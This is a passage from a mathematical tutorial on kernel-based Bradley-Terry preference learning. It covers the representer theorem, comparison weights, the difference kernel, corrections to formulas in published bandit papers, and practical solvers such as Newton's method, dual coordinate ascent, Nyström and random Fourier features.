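Let V be the set of all weighted sums of g₁, ..., gₙ. It has at most n dimensions, so every f in the RKHS splits in exactly one way into u + v, where u lies in V and v is orthogonal to everything in V. The orthogonal part leaves every predicted difference unchanged, because

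⟨f, gᵢ⟩ = ⟨u, gᵢ⟩ + ⟨v, gᵢ⟩ = ⟨u, gᵢ⟩.

But v does add to the norm. By Pythagoras' theorem ‖f‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², and therefore

J(f) = J(u) + (λ/2)‖v‖².

Deleting v lowers the objective unless v is zero. The minimiser exists and is unique, so it lies in V, which proves the theorem.

If the only comparison is between restaurants A and B, the orthogonal functions are exactly those with equal values at A and B. One might be zero at both and peak at a restaurant across town. The data provide no evidence for such a peak, and the penalty removes it.

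### Which conditions matter

*Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning* (Morteza, 2023) traces the theorem to Kimeldorf and Wahba's 1971 work in approximation theory, and the general version to Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola in 2001. In the general version, the loss can be any function of the values of f at finitely many points, and the penalty can be any strictly increasing function of the RKHS norm. The only property of the logistic loss used in the proof above is that it depends on f through finitely many values, so the same form holds for the probit, hinge and squared losses. A non-convex loss might have several minimisers, but they would all have this form.

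The restriction to finitely many points excludes some reasonable requirements. If the guide required that utility never fall as the hygiene rating rises, the constraint would involve f everywhere, and deleting v might violate it. The condition on the penalty also matters, because a different penalty, such as one on the largest absolute value of f, might increase when v is deleted. With no penalty, adding any v to a solution gives another solution, so a minimiser need not lie in V.

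The split must also use the problem's own inner product. Morteza illustrates this with a different task, in which a person prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point, and the algorithm must learn both the point and the distance measure. In his example, the items are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the ideal point is at (0, t). Their squared distances from the ideal point differ by 4t under the learned distance, so moving that point straight down towards the line through the items changes the predicted preference. Moving it in the direction (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the line under the learned distance's inner product, does not change the prediction. The Bradley-Terry estimator avoids this difficulty because the same inner product gives both the values of f and the penalty.

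### The finite problem

Substituting the weighted sum into J requires only the inner products between the functions gᵢ. These form the Gram matrix K, with entries

Kᵢⱼ = ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ = k(wᵢ, wⱼ) + k(lᵢ, lⱼ) − k(wᵢ, lⱼ) − k(lᵢ, wⱼ).

The predicted difference for comparison i is the i-th entry of Kα, and the squared norm of f is αᵀKα. The finite problem is therefore to minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−(Kα)ᵢ)) + (λ/2) αᵀKα.

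Once the weights are known, the utility of any item x, including one that nobody has compared, is

f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ (k(x, wᵢ) − k(x, lᵢ)).

Suppose that A beat B and B beat C, that any two of these restaurants have a similarity of 0.5, and that λ = 1. Each comparison has an inner product of 1 with itself. The inner product between the two comparisons is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is negative because B won one and lost the other. The two weights are equal by symmetry, and solving the problem gives 0.44 for each. The utilities are 0.22 for A, 0 for B and −0.22 for C. The model now gives A a 56% chance of beating B again, down from 60% when A's win was the only comparison, because B's win over C has raised B's utility. It also gives A a 61% chance of beating C, although nobody has compared those two.

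### Each weight measures the remaining surprise

At the minimum, a small change to f̂ in any direction must leave J unchanged to first order. Replace f̂ with f̂ + εg, where g is any function in the RKHS, and take the derivative with respect to ε at zero. The slope of log(1 + exp(−d)) is −(1 − s(d)), so

−Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)⟨gᵢ, g⟩ + λ⟨f̂, g⟩ = 0,

where pᵢ = s(f̂(wᵢ) − f̂(lᵢ)) is the fitted probability of the observed outcome. The equation holds for every g only if λf̂ equals the sum of (1 − pᵢ)gᵢ. Hence

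αᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/λ.

Each comparison raises the estimated utility of its winner and lowers that of its loser, with a weight proportional to the probability that the fitted model gives to the opposite outcome. If the model gives the observed outcome a probability of 95%, the weight is 0.05/λ; if it gives 10%, the weight is 0.9/λ. Because pᵢ depends on f̂, and therefore on all the weights, solving for them requires an iterative method.

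Suppose that A beat B three times and lost once, again with a similarity of 0.5 and λ = 1. The fitted probability that A wins is 62%. Each of A's wins has a weight of 0.38 and its loss has a weight of 0.62, so the loss affects the estimate more than any single win. The three wins together still outweigh the loss, so A is about 0.5 units ahead of B.

In this example all four functions gᵢ are the same up to sign, so K is not invertible and other weights give the same utility function. For example, the first win could have a weight of 0.5 and the other three comparisons a weight of zero. The function f̂ is unique even when its weights are not, and the formula gives one valid set.

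Since pᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1, every weight given by the formula lies strictly between 0 and 1/λ. The formula also gives a better bound on the size of the estimate. Writing dᵢ for the predicted differences,

‖f̂‖² = αᵀKα = Σᵢ αᵢdᵢ = (1/λ) Σᵢ dᵢ/(1 + exp(dᵢ)).

The function d/(1 + exp(d)) never exceeds 0.28, so ‖f̂‖² is at most 0.28n/λ. That is a fifth of the bound obtained by comparing f̂ with the zero function.

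Christmann and Zhou (2015), in *On the Robustness of Regularized Pairwise Learning Methods Based on Kernels*, prove a similar formula for a broad class of smooth losses with bounded derivatives. Their loss is averaged over all pairs of observations and their penalty is λ‖f‖², without the factor of one half, so the weights are minus the slope of the loss divided by 2λ. The data can follow any probability distribution, and the weighted sum then becomes an expected value. They use the formula to show that, for convex losses, a change in the distribution moves the fitted function by at most 1/λ times the resulting change in the average pull, computed with the slopes at their original values. This generalises the robustness to single misclicks that bounded slopes provide.

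### Why a support vector machine needs fewer comparisons

Replacing the logistic loss with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − d) changes only the slope in the formula. When the winner's lead d is less than 1, the slope is −1 and the comparison gets a weight of 1/λ. When d is more than 1, the slope and the weight are both zero. A comparison with a lead of exactly 1 can have any weight from 0 to 1/λ.

The resulting solution is often sparse, meaning that many weights are zero. If 90,000 of 100,000 comparisons have leads above 1, the fitted utility depends on at most the remaining 10,000, and refitting without the other 90,000 would give the same function. Christmann and Zhou describe a version for items with numerical ratings, in which the required lead equals the difference between the two ratings. For example, an item rated 5 must lead an item rated 2 by at least 3 units before their comparison stops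 affecting the fit.

The logistic loss never gives a weight of exactly zero. A comparison whose winner leads by 3 units has a weight of 0.05/λ, and one with a lead of 10 has a weight of 0.00005/λ. The guide must therefore either keep every comparison or drop those with tiny weights and accept a small error. The advantage over the hinge loss is that each weight corresponds to a fitted probability.

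### One weight per item

The same restaurant usually appears in several comparisons, so its kernel function appears in several of the gᵢ. Collecting these terms gives

f̂ = a₁k(·, x₁) + ... + aₘk(·, xₘ),

where x₁, ..., xₘ are the distinct items in the data. The weight aⱼ is the sum of αᵢ over the comparisons that item j won, minus the sum over those it lost. Each αᵢ is added once and subtracted once, so the item weights sum to zero.

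The item weights have a simple meaning. A win with fitted probability p contributes 1 − p, which is one actual win less the p wins that the model expected. A loss in which the winner had fitted probability p contributes −(1 − p), which is no win less the 1 − p that the model expected. Adding these up gives

aⱼ = (actual wins of j − expected wins of j)/λ.

In the example with four comparisons, A won 3 times and the model expected about 2.5 wins, so A's weight is about 0.5. B won once and the model expected about 1.5 wins, so B's weight is about −0.5. If no item resembles any other, each item's utility equals its weight. This is why the scores sum to zero under the independent priors that Fageot and colleagues use.

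We can also solve for the item weights a directly. Let G be the m × m matrix of similarities between items, with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The utilities of the items are the entries of Ga, and the penalty is (λ/2)aᵀGa. When G is invertible, the minimising weights sum to zero without an added constraint.

The item form is smaller when there are fewer items than comparisons. With 10,000 restaurants and 100,000 comparisons, it has a tenth of the unknowns, and G has a hundredth of the entries of K. For Zhao and colleagues' paintings, each category would need either 50 item weights or about 600 comparison weights, even after merging repeated judgements of the same pair.

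For chatbot data, K is often smaller than G. If every answer appears in only one comparison, n comparisons involve 2n answers, so K has a quarter as many entries as G. The extra item weights add no flexibility, because the two answers in each comparison always have equal and opposite weights. In general, the item weights sum to zero within every group of items that comparisons link together. The number of free weights is therefore m minus the number of such groups, and it is never more than n.

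### The difference kernel

The entries of K come from a function that takes two pairs of items:

k_D((x, x'), (z, z')) = k(x, z) + k(x', z') − k(x, z') − k(x', z).

The difference kernel k_D, which papers on bandits call the dueling kernel, is the inner product of k(·, x) − k(·, x') with k(·, z) − k(·, z'), so it is symmetric and positive semi-definite. Its value is high when the two winners resemble each other and the two losers resemble each other, but neither winner resembles the other pair's loser. Swapping the items in one pair reverses the sign. With the linear kernel, k_D is (x − x') · (z − z'), and the method becomes ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

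Now let h(x, x') = f(x) − f(x'). In terms of h, the task is to minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−h(wᵢ, lᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖h‖²,

where the norm is that of the space generated by k_D. This is kernel logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its inputs here are pairs of items, and the outcome is whether the item listed first won. Software that accepts a ready-made Gram matrix can fit the model without knowing anything about preferences. Pásztor and colleagues use the same reduction in their theory. They prove confidence bounds for yes-or-no feedback on single items and then substitute the difference kernel to obtain bounds for comparisons.

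General-purpose software often adds an intercept, a constant that the penalty does not affect. It should usually be turned off here. If the data list the winner first in every row, all the outcomes are "yes" and the intercept grows without bound. If each row instead lists the items in the order the judge saw them, the intercept is useful because it measures the advantage of coming first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found such an advantage among model judges.

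Kernels on pairs can take other forms. Gensler and Christmann (2020) study general prediction functions of two items in *On the robustness of kernel-based pairwise learning* and treat utility differences as a special case. The difference kernel generates only functions that satisfy h(x, z) = h(x, y) + h(y, z), so a single utility function can explain all the predictions. More general kernels drop this restriction and can represent circular preferences.

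### When the two norms agree

The original objective penalises the norm of f, while kernel logistic regression penalises the norm of h. In their Proposition 4, Pásztor and colleagues prove that the two are equal on the assumption that the kernel's eigenfunctions average to zero over all items. These are functions e₁, e₂, ... into which the kernel decomposes, with positive eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, ...:

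k(x, x') = Σⱼ μⱼ eⱼ(x) eⱼ(x').

The paper also says that the assumption holds automatically for translation-invariant kernels on symmetric domains, and gives the Matérn family, a common alternative to the Gaussian kernel, as an example. This cannot be right, because a Matérn kernel is positive everywhere and so has a positive mean. Averaging both sides of the kernel's eigenfunction expansion over all x and x' shows that this mean is the sum of the eigenvalues, each multiplied by the squared mean of its eigenfunction. The sum would be zero if every eigenfunction averaged to zero.

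Without the assumption, the norm of h is the smallest norm of any f that produces it. This follows from a standard property of feature maps, because h(x, x') is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x'), which makes these differences a feature map for k_D. Two utility functions produce the same h exactly when they differ by a constant. If the RKHS contains no constant function except zero, only one f produces each h, so the norms of f and h are always equal. The Gaussian kernel's RKHS meets this condition on any open region of feature space.

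If the RKHS does contain constants, as it does for a Matérn kernel on an interval, the function with the smallest norm is the one orthogonal to them in the RKHS inner product. The norm of h therefore equals the norm of f if f is orthogonal to the constants, and is smaller otherwise. In the extreme case, f is a non-zero constant, so its norm is positive while the norm of h is zero.

The difference does not affect the estimator. The inner product of a constant c with gᵢ is c − c = 0, so every gᵢ is orthogonal to the constants, and f̂ is too. Fitting f with k and fitting h with k_D therefore always give the same predictions. The theory also still holds, because Pásztor and colleagues assume only an upper limit on the norm of f, and the norm of h never exceeds that of f.

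One can also satisfy their assumption without changing any prediction. Replacing k(x, x') with k(x, x') + u(x) + u(x'), where u is any function that keeps the kernel valid, leaves k_D unchanged because the added terms cancel. It shifts all the fitted utilities by the same constant. A suitable u makes the kernel average to zero over the items in each argument, so its eigenfunctions also average to zero.

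### A discrepancy in published formulas

Three papers on preference bandits give a different penalty for the finite problem. Proposition 1 of Pásztor and colleagues (2024), the 2025 paper by Kayal and colleagues, and Appendix E.2 of *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (September 2026) all use

(λ/2)(α₁² + ... + αₙ²)

in place of (λ/2)αᵀKα. All three start from the correct penalty on the function and change it when they switch to the weights.

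The squared length of α equals the squared norm of f for every α only if K is the identity matrix, because the weights α multiply the functions gᵢ, which generally have different lengths and are not orthogonal to one another. The two quantities are easy to confuse because the squared norm does equal the squared length of a different weight vector. If f(x) is written as θ · φ(x), with features φ(x) whose inner products give the kernel, then the squared norm of f is the squared length of the shortest θ that gives f.

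Minimising with the plain squared length gives a different estimator. Write 1 − p for the vector with entries 1 − pᵢ. The correct estimator has predicted differences Kα = K(1 − p)/λ. With the plain penalty, setting the gradient to zero gives α = K(1 − p)/λ, and the predicted differences become

Kα = K²(1 − p)/λ.

This is what the correct estimator would predict on the training pairs if its Gram matrix were K². The (i, j) entry of K² is the sum of KᵢₘKₘⱼ over all comparisons m. Two comparisons therefore count as similar if they resemble the same comparisons in the data, and adding comparisons changes how similar the existing ones are.

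The plain penalty also depends on how the weight is divided among comparisons, not just on the utility function. Suppose f = a·g₁, where g₁ comes from a single pair of restaurants. If one diner compared them, the plain penalty is (λ/2)a². If ten diners compared them with the same result, the weight can be split into ten parts of a/10, which reduces the plain penalty to a tenth of that. The correct penalty is (λ/2)a²K₁₁ in both cases.

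The two penalties also treat patterns differently. For a pattern of predicted differences that is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ and squared length c, the correct penalty is λc/(2μ) and the plain one is λc/(2μ²). Compared with the correct penalty, the plain one therefore favours patterns with large eigenvalues, which are broad patterns shared by many comparisons, and suppresses finer distinctions. Adjusting λ can make up for this only if all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. For instance, if no item resembles any other and none appears in more than one comparison, K is twice the identity, and doubling λ in the plain penalty restores the correct estimator.

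The appendix proofs in Pásztor and colleagues' paper use the correct norm. They represent f by its feature weights θ and derive a condition for the minimum that rearranges to αᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/λ, so the paper's confidence bounds apply to the correct estimator. The formula for confidence interval width in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* also matches the RKHS penalty. Kayal and colleagues' formula for kernel ridge regression uses the weights (K + λI)⁻¹o for numerical observations o, which is the form that the penalty αᵀKα gives. The plain penalty would give (K² + λI)⁻¹Ko.

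A programmer might copy the finite formula into code. Later versions of the three papers may correct it, so a revision is worth checking for first. The programmer can also test a fitted model directly. If K is invertible, λαᵢ must equal 1 − pᵢ for every comparison, up to numerical error. If K is not invertible, this equality need not hold for each weight, but λKα must still equal K(1 − p).

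## Computing the estimate

A program has to find the weights α = (1 − p)/λ in steps, because p depends on α. Each step of Newton's method approximates the objective with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current weights, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic.

### Newton's method

Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and let r = (1 − p) − λα be the residual, which is zero at the solution. The gradient of the objective with respect to α is −Kr, and the matrix of second derivatives is K(λI + WK). A Newton step Δ must therefore satisfy K(λI + WK)Δ = Kr, and for this it is enough to solve

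(λI + WK)Δ = r.

This system has exactly one solution even when K is not invertible, because WK has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive. The algorithm is:

1. Compute K, and set α = 0.
2. Compute the predicted differences d = Kα and the probabilities pᵢ = s(dᵢ).
3. Compute r, and stop if its largest entry is below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸.
4. Solve (λI + WK)Δ = r.
5. Replace α with α + Δ, or with a shorter step if the full one fails the test described below, and return to 2.

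The right tolerance depends on λ. The RKHS distance between the current function and the minimiser is at most √(rᵀKr)/λ, so a residual that is negligible at λ = 1 may not be at λ = 0.0001.

Each full step is also a weighted kernel ridge regression in which comparison i has target dᵢ + 1/pᵢ and weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). In the first step every probability is one half, so every target is 2. Later steps give little weight to comparisons for which pᵢ is near 0 or 1.

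Two details matter in code. The matrix WK is not symmetric, but the fast and stable Cholesky factorisation requires a symmetric matrix. One can factorise B = λI + W^½KW^½ instead and compute

Δ = (r − W^½B⁻¹W^½Kr)/λ.

exp(−d) overflows in double precision when d is below about −709. For negative d, the program should compute the loss in the equivalent form −d + log(1 + exp(d)).

### An example with three items

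Suppose three items have values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, the kernel is exp(−(x − x')²/2), and λ = 0.5. Item 1 beat item 0, and item 2 beat item 1. The similarities are 0.6065 between neighbours and 0.1353 between items 0 and 2. The diagonal entries of K are 2 − 2 × 0.6065 = 0.7869, and the off-diagonal entries are 2 × 0.6065 − 1 − 0.1353 = 0.0777.

The two weights are equal by symmetry, so multiplying by K amounts to multiplying by the sum of a row, which is exactly 1 − exp(−2), or 0.8647. At α = 0 both probabilities are 0.5, both residuals are 0.5, and the entries of W are 0.25. The first step is

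0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8647) = 0.698.

The predicted differences are now 0.8647 × 0.698 = 0.604, which gives probabilities of 0.6465. The residual falls to 0.3535 − 0.3491 = 0.0044, and the next step is 0.0044/(0.5 + 0.2285 × 0.8647) = 0.0063.

| Steps taken | Each weight | Probability of each observed outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6982 | 0.6465 | 0.0044 |
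| 2 | 0.7045 | 0.6477 | 0.000001 |

Item 1 won once and lost once with equal weights, so its kernel function cancels, and the fitted utility is

f̂(x) = 0.7045 × (k(x, 2) − k(x, 0)).

The utilities of items 0, 1 and 2 are −0.609, 0 and 0.609. Each observed outcome has a fitted probability of 64.8%, and the model gives item 2 a 77.2% chance of beating item 0, although nobody compared them. The solution also passes the check on the weights, since 0.5 × 0.7045 and 1 − 0.6477 are both 0.352.

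The same formula applies to new items. An item at 3 has a utility of 0.42, below that of item 2, even though the higher item won in both comparisons. Functions built from a Gaussian kernel return to zero away from the data, so the upward trend does not continue.

If the penalty were the plain squared length of α, as printed in the three bandit papers, each observed outcome would have a probability of 63.4% instead of 64.8%. An error this small is easy to miss in the predictions, so the check on the weights is useful.

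### When a full step is too long

Newton's method can overshoot if it starts far from the solution. Suppose two restaurants, A and B, have a similarity of 0.5, and λ = 0.001. The guide mistakenly records that B beat A, and the fitted utility function puts A 5.2 units behind B. The guide then corrects the record and restarts the algorithm from the old utility function. The new solution has A 5.2 units ahead, but the first full Newton step puts A 156 units ahead and raises the objective from 5.3 to 12.1. This happens because the old utility function gave B's win a probability near 1. At that starting point, the loss for the corrected comparison is almost a straight line, so the quadratic approximation has its minimum far away.

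The usual remedy is a damped step. The program tries the full step first and halves it until the objective falls by at least a small fraction of what the slope predicts, for example until

J(α + tΔ) ≤ J(α) − 0.0001 t rᵀKΔ.

Here, halving the step once is enough and lowers the objective to 2.8. The test takes little computation because the program computes KΔ once and reuses it for every t. A short enough step always passes, since Δ is a descent direction unless the function is already the minimiser.

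In this example, starting from α = 0 avoids the overshoot, and seven full steps reach the solution. Starting there may still overshoot when there are many overlapping comparisons, so any general program should include the test.

Another remedy is to replace every entry of W with 1/4, the largest possible value of p(1 − p). The quadratic then lies above the true objective everywhere except at the current point, so a full step never raises the objective. From the old function in the example, the first such step moves A from 5.2 units behind to 1.3 behind. But close to the solution the true curvature is about 40 times smaller than assumed, so each tenfold reduction of the error takes about 90 steps.

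Overshooting becomes more likely as λ shrinks. *Globally Convergent Newton Methods for Ill-conditioned Generalized Self-concordant Losses* (Marteau-Ferey, Bach and Rudi, 2019) proves that Newton steps converge very quickly within a region around the minimum, but this region shrinks with λ. The paper's algorithm therefore solves a sequence of easier problems, starting with a λ so large that the zero function is already close to the solution. It takes two approximate Newton steps, lowers λ a little, and repeats until it reaches the value the user wants. Each solution lies inside the region of fast convergence for the next problem. The number of reductions grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the solution.

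### The dual problem

The weights can also be found by solving a different optimisation problem, in the variables bᵢ = λαᵢ. The starting point is a formula for the logistic loss as a maximum:

log(1 + exp(−d)) = max over 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 of [−bd − b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b)].

The maximum occurs at b = 1/(1 + exp(d)), which is 1 − p. Substituting this formula for each loss and then minimising over f gives f = (b₁g₁ + ... + bₙgₙ)/λ, and the dual problem is to maximise

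D(b) = −Σᵢ [bᵢ log bᵢ + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − bᵢ)] − bᵀKb/(2λ)

with every bᵢ between 0 and 1.

For any permitted b, D(b) is at most the minimum of J, and the two are equal at the solution. The current value of J is therefore above its minimum by at most the difference between J and D. In the three-item example, J is 1.08311 and D is 1.08302 after the first Newton step, so J is within 0.00009 of its minimum.

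The dual is most useful when K is too large to store, because a program can update one variable, or a block of them, with the rest fixed, using only the corresponding rows of K. In the example, both variables start at 0.5. Solving for the first gives 0.3484, solving for the second gives 0.3524, and solving for the first again gives 0.3522, which is correct to four decimals. Convergence is fast here because the off-diagonal entry of K is small, but it takes much longer when the comparisons overlap heavily.

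*Joker* (Zhang and Lai, 2025), which presents a method for training kernel models with little memory, also points to the curvature. The matrix of second derivatives contains K once in the dual, but contains the product KWK in the original problem in α. Multiplying by K twice exaggerates the contrast between its large and small eigenvalues, which slows gradient-based methods. Newton's method on the reduced system above already removes the extra factor of K, so it gains little from the dual for moderate n.

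In the dual, the slope and curvature of the logarithmic terms grow without limit as bᵢ approaches 0 or 1, which happens when the model is nearly certain about a comparison. Computing 1 − bᵢ can also lose most of its accurate digits. Zhang and Lai keep the variables slightly away from 0 and 1, cap the curvature, and update larger blocks at a time. They also use a trust region, a maximum step length that the program shortens after predicting the fall in the objective poorly and lengthens after predicting it well.

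### Time and memory

With n comparisons, K has n² entries, and solving the linear system by Cholesky factorisation takes about n³/3 operations. For 10,000 comparisons, K fills 800 MB in double precision, and each Newton step takes roughly three seconds at 100 billion operations a second. For 100,000 comparisons, K would fill 80 GB and each step would take nearly an hour.

The cost of the item form depends mainly on the number of distinct items, m. For 100,000 comparisons among 10,000 restaurants, it needs 800 MB and three seconds per step again. With G for the similarities between items and e for the actual wins less the expected wins, the Newton system becomes

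(λI + LG)Δa = e − λa,

where a contains the item weights. The matrix L has −p(1 − p) in the entries for each pair of items that somebody compared, added up if the pair recurs. Each diagonal entry is the sum of p(1 − p) over that item's comparisons. In the three-item example at α = 0, its rows are (0.25, −0.25, 0), (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25) and (0, −0.25, 0.25).

Stanford's materials also use Newton's method over the items and give the running time as m³ per step, but they write the curvature of the likelihood as a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is the curvature with respect to the utility difference in each comparison. The curvature with respect to the item utilities also has negative off-diagonal entries, which the materials omit. Those entries are needed because raising the utilities of both items in a comparison by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged.

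Gradient methods avoid solving the linear system. Pásztor and colleagues mention computing the estimate by gradient descent, and their experiments used at most 2,000 comparisons. Stanford's materials recommend Adam, a variant that adapts the step length for each parameter, as the default for preference learning. A gradient step takes only about n² operations, but the number of steps depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Measured in the RKHS norm, this ratio can be as large as (λ + μ/4)/λ, where μ is the largest eigenvalue of K. With μ = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, that is about 2,500, and plain gradient descent may need thousands of steps.

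Automatic differentiation software returns −Kr as the gradient in α, and the extra factor of K makes the ratio worse. Moving α in the direction r instead follows the gradient in the RKHS and removes that factor.

The conjugate gradient method lies between the two. It solves the linear system approximately, using only products of the matrix with vectors. To multiply K by a vector v, the program can add each entry of v to the winner's total and subtract it from the loser's, multiply the totals by G, and then subtract the loser's result from the winner's for each comparison. This takes about m² + n operations and does not require forming K.

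Most users fit the model many times, with different penalties and different subsets of the data. *TorchKM* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a GPU library that shares work between these fits. It computes the eigendecomposition of the Gram matrix once, in O(n³) time, after which each update takes O(n²) time for any λ. Reusing the decomposition requires a fixed bound on the curvature, which is 1/4 for the logistic loss, because a W that changed at every step would require a new decomposition each time. In the three-item example, two steps with this bound give weights of 0.7043, compared with 0.7045 for two Newton steps.

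In a test with 20,000 examples and 1,000 features, TorchKM trained and tuned a support vector machine in 129 seconds. ThunderSVM, an earlier library for graphics processors, took 581 seconds, and the general-purpose library scikit-learn had not finished after eight hours. TorchKM also includes kernel logistic regression, but Zhang and colleagues did not publish timings for it.

### The Nyström approximation

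Beyond a few tens of thousands of items, even G becomes too large. The Nyström approximation restricts the search to utilities that are weighted sums of M kernel functions, centred on M chosen items. It works as follows:

1. Choose M items z₁, ..., z_M from the data, for example at random.
2. Compute the M × M matrix of similarities between them, and factorise it as TᵀT, where T is upper triangular.
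3. For each item x, compute the M similarities v(x) = (k(x, z₁), ..., k(x, z_M)), and solve Tᵀψ(x) = v(x) to get M features ψ(x).
4. For each comparison, subtract the loser's features from the winner's to get uᵢ = ψ(wᵢ) − ψ(lᵢ).
5. Find the vector θ that minimises Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−θ · uᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The fitted utility is θ · ψ(x). The fifth step is ordinary logistic regression with M unknowns and no intercept. The plain squared length of θ is the correct penalty because the factor T makes the RKHS norm of the restricted utility equal to the length of θ.

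The quality of the result depends on which items serve as centres. In the three-item example, using items 0 and 2 as centres reproduces the exact solution, because item 1 has zero weight in that solution. With item 2 as the only centre, the probabilities of the two observed outcomes fall from 64.8% each to 58.5% and 57.1%.

Marteau-Ferey and colleagues prove how many centres are enough to keep the best known rate of learning for logistic and similar losses. If the program picks centres uniformly at random, M must be roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ applies to the averaged loss. For the summed loss, this becomes n/λ, which may save nothing. A better method picks each item with a probability based on its leverage score, which measures how poorly the other items can reproduce it. M then only needs to be proportional to the effective dimension, up to a logarithmic factor. The effective dimension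 is roughly the number of eigenvalues large enough for the data, rather than the penalty, to determine the fit. It is often far smaller than n, especially with smooth kernels and few features.

### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features replace the chosen items with random waves. For the Gaussian kernel with length-scale ℓ, the steps are:

1. Draw M frequency vectors ω₁, ..., ω_M from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance I/ℓ².
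2. Draw M phases c₁, ..., c_M uniformly between 0 and 2π.
3. Give each item x the features ψⱼ(x) = √(2/M) cos(ωⱼ · x + cⱼ).
4. Subtract the loser's features from the winner's, and fit the same logistic regression as before.

The features approximate the kernel because the product of a feature's values at x and x' equals the kernel on average. This product, 2 cos(ω · x + c) cos(ω · x' + c), equals cos(ω · (x − x')) plus a second cosine that averages to zero over the random phase c. Averaging the first cosine over the random frequencies ω gives the kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/(2ℓ²)). With 1,000 features, the estimate of a similarity of 0.607 has a standard error of about 0.026, and quadrupling the number of features halves the error.

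Zhang and Lai print the covariance of the frequencies as ℓ²I instead of the correct I/ℓ². The two are equal when the length-scale ℓ is 1, so a test at that value would not detect the mistake. With ℓ = 5, the printed version would give the kernel for a length-scale of 0.2.

The method requires a kernel whose frequency distribution is known. The difference kernel does not depend only on the difference between two pairs, so the standard recipe does not apply to it directly. The program must instead build features for single items and then subtract them.

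The Nyström method works with any kernel and adapts its features to the data, and Zhang and Lai acknowledge that most researchers have preferred it. They chose random features because their algorithm recomputes the features for each block of data. With Nyström centres, each new item would require about M² operations in addition to computing the similarities, and the program would also have to store the factor T.

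### Very large data sets

The table leaves out constant factors and the computation needed to evaluate the kernel. For the two approximate methods, it also uses n for the number of items.

| Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, one weight per comparison | n² | n³ per step |
| Newton, one weight per item | m² + n | m³ + n per step |
| M features, direct solution | nM + M² | nM² + M³ per step |
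| M Nyström centres, conjugate gradients | M² + n | M³ for setting up, then nM + M² per iteration |

Marteau-Ferey and colleagues use the last method together with their decreasing sequence of penalties. They compute a preconditioner, an approximate inverse, from a sample of the data to keep the number of conjugate gradient iterations small. They tested the algorithm on two collections of particle-physics records, Susy with 5 million examples and Higgs with 11 million, using 10,000 and 25,000 centres on one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. It converged in far fewer passes over the data than an accelerated stochastic gradient method, and on Susy it misclassified 19.5% of the test examples. The best penalties were 10⁻¹⁰ for Susy and 10⁻⁹ for Higgs. They look very small because the loss is averaged and the penalty lacks the factor of one half. On the summed scale, by the formula in the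 paper, they are about 0.001 and 0.02.

The weakness of this approach is its memory use, because the preconditioner has M² entries. Zhang and Lai estimate that 120,000 centres need at least 55 GB, even in single precision. Their own method combines random features with block updates in the dual. They compared it with LogFalkon, an implementation of the Newton approach, on a consumer graphics card with 10 GB of memory.

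| Data set | Method | Time | Graphics memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susy | LogFalkon | 13 min | 6.5 GB | 80.49% |
| Susy | Joker | 1.1 h | 1.7 GB | 80.42% |
| Higgs | LogFalkon | 45 min | 9.9 GB | 73.04% |
| Higgs | Joker | 1.6 h | 2.6 GB | 74.17% |

Joker used about a quarter of the memory and took two to five times as long. It was more accurate on Higgs partly because the card's small memory limited LogFalkon to 25,000 centres. Zhang and Lai cite an earlier result of about 74.2% for a related method with 100,000 centres. Joker is therefore an alternative when memory is short, but the Newton approach is faster when its matrices fit. Both tests used ordinary classification, and the results may differ for sparse pairwise comparisons among many items.

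For most preference data, general software is enough. TorchKM is open source under the MIT licence and available from PyPI. Its published examples compute a Gaussian kernel from feature vectors. Applying that kernel to a pair's concatenated feature vectors does not give the difference kernel, so the user must supply either K or the subtracted features. TorchKM's formula for support vector machines also includes an intercept, which is unwanted here.

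With scikit-learn, a user can build Nyström or random Fourier features for each item, take the difference between the two items' features in each comparison, and run logistic regression on the differences with no intercept and C set to 1/λ. For an exact fit to a few thousand comparisons, the rows of a Cholesky factor of K can serve as the features. The logistic regression raises an error if every label is the same. Reversing the order of the items in about half the comparisons, which changes the sign of the feature difference and the label together, avoids the error without changing the estimate.

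## Choosing the kernel and the penalty, and checking the fit

The algorithms above take a kernel and a value of λ as inputs. The data can guide both choices, but where there are no comparisons, the kernel almost entirely determines the utilities.

### What each kernel assumes

The linear kernel assumes that each feature has a constant effect. The Gaussian kernel allows curves, but only very smooth ones. Its functions have derivatives of every order, and their values on any small interval determine them everywhere else.

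The Matérn kernels let the user choose the smoothness through a parameter ν. With r for the distance between two items and ℓ for the length-scale, the common versions are:

- ν = 1/2: exp(−r/ℓ)
- ν = 3/2: (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)
- ν = 5/2: (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

As ν grows, the kernel approaches the Gaussian. With one feature and ν = 1/2, the utility can have kinks. For example, it might stay flat as the price rises to the limit of an expense account, then fall. None of these kernels generates functions that jump. *DT-PBO* (2025) allows jumps by replacing the kernel model with decision trees.

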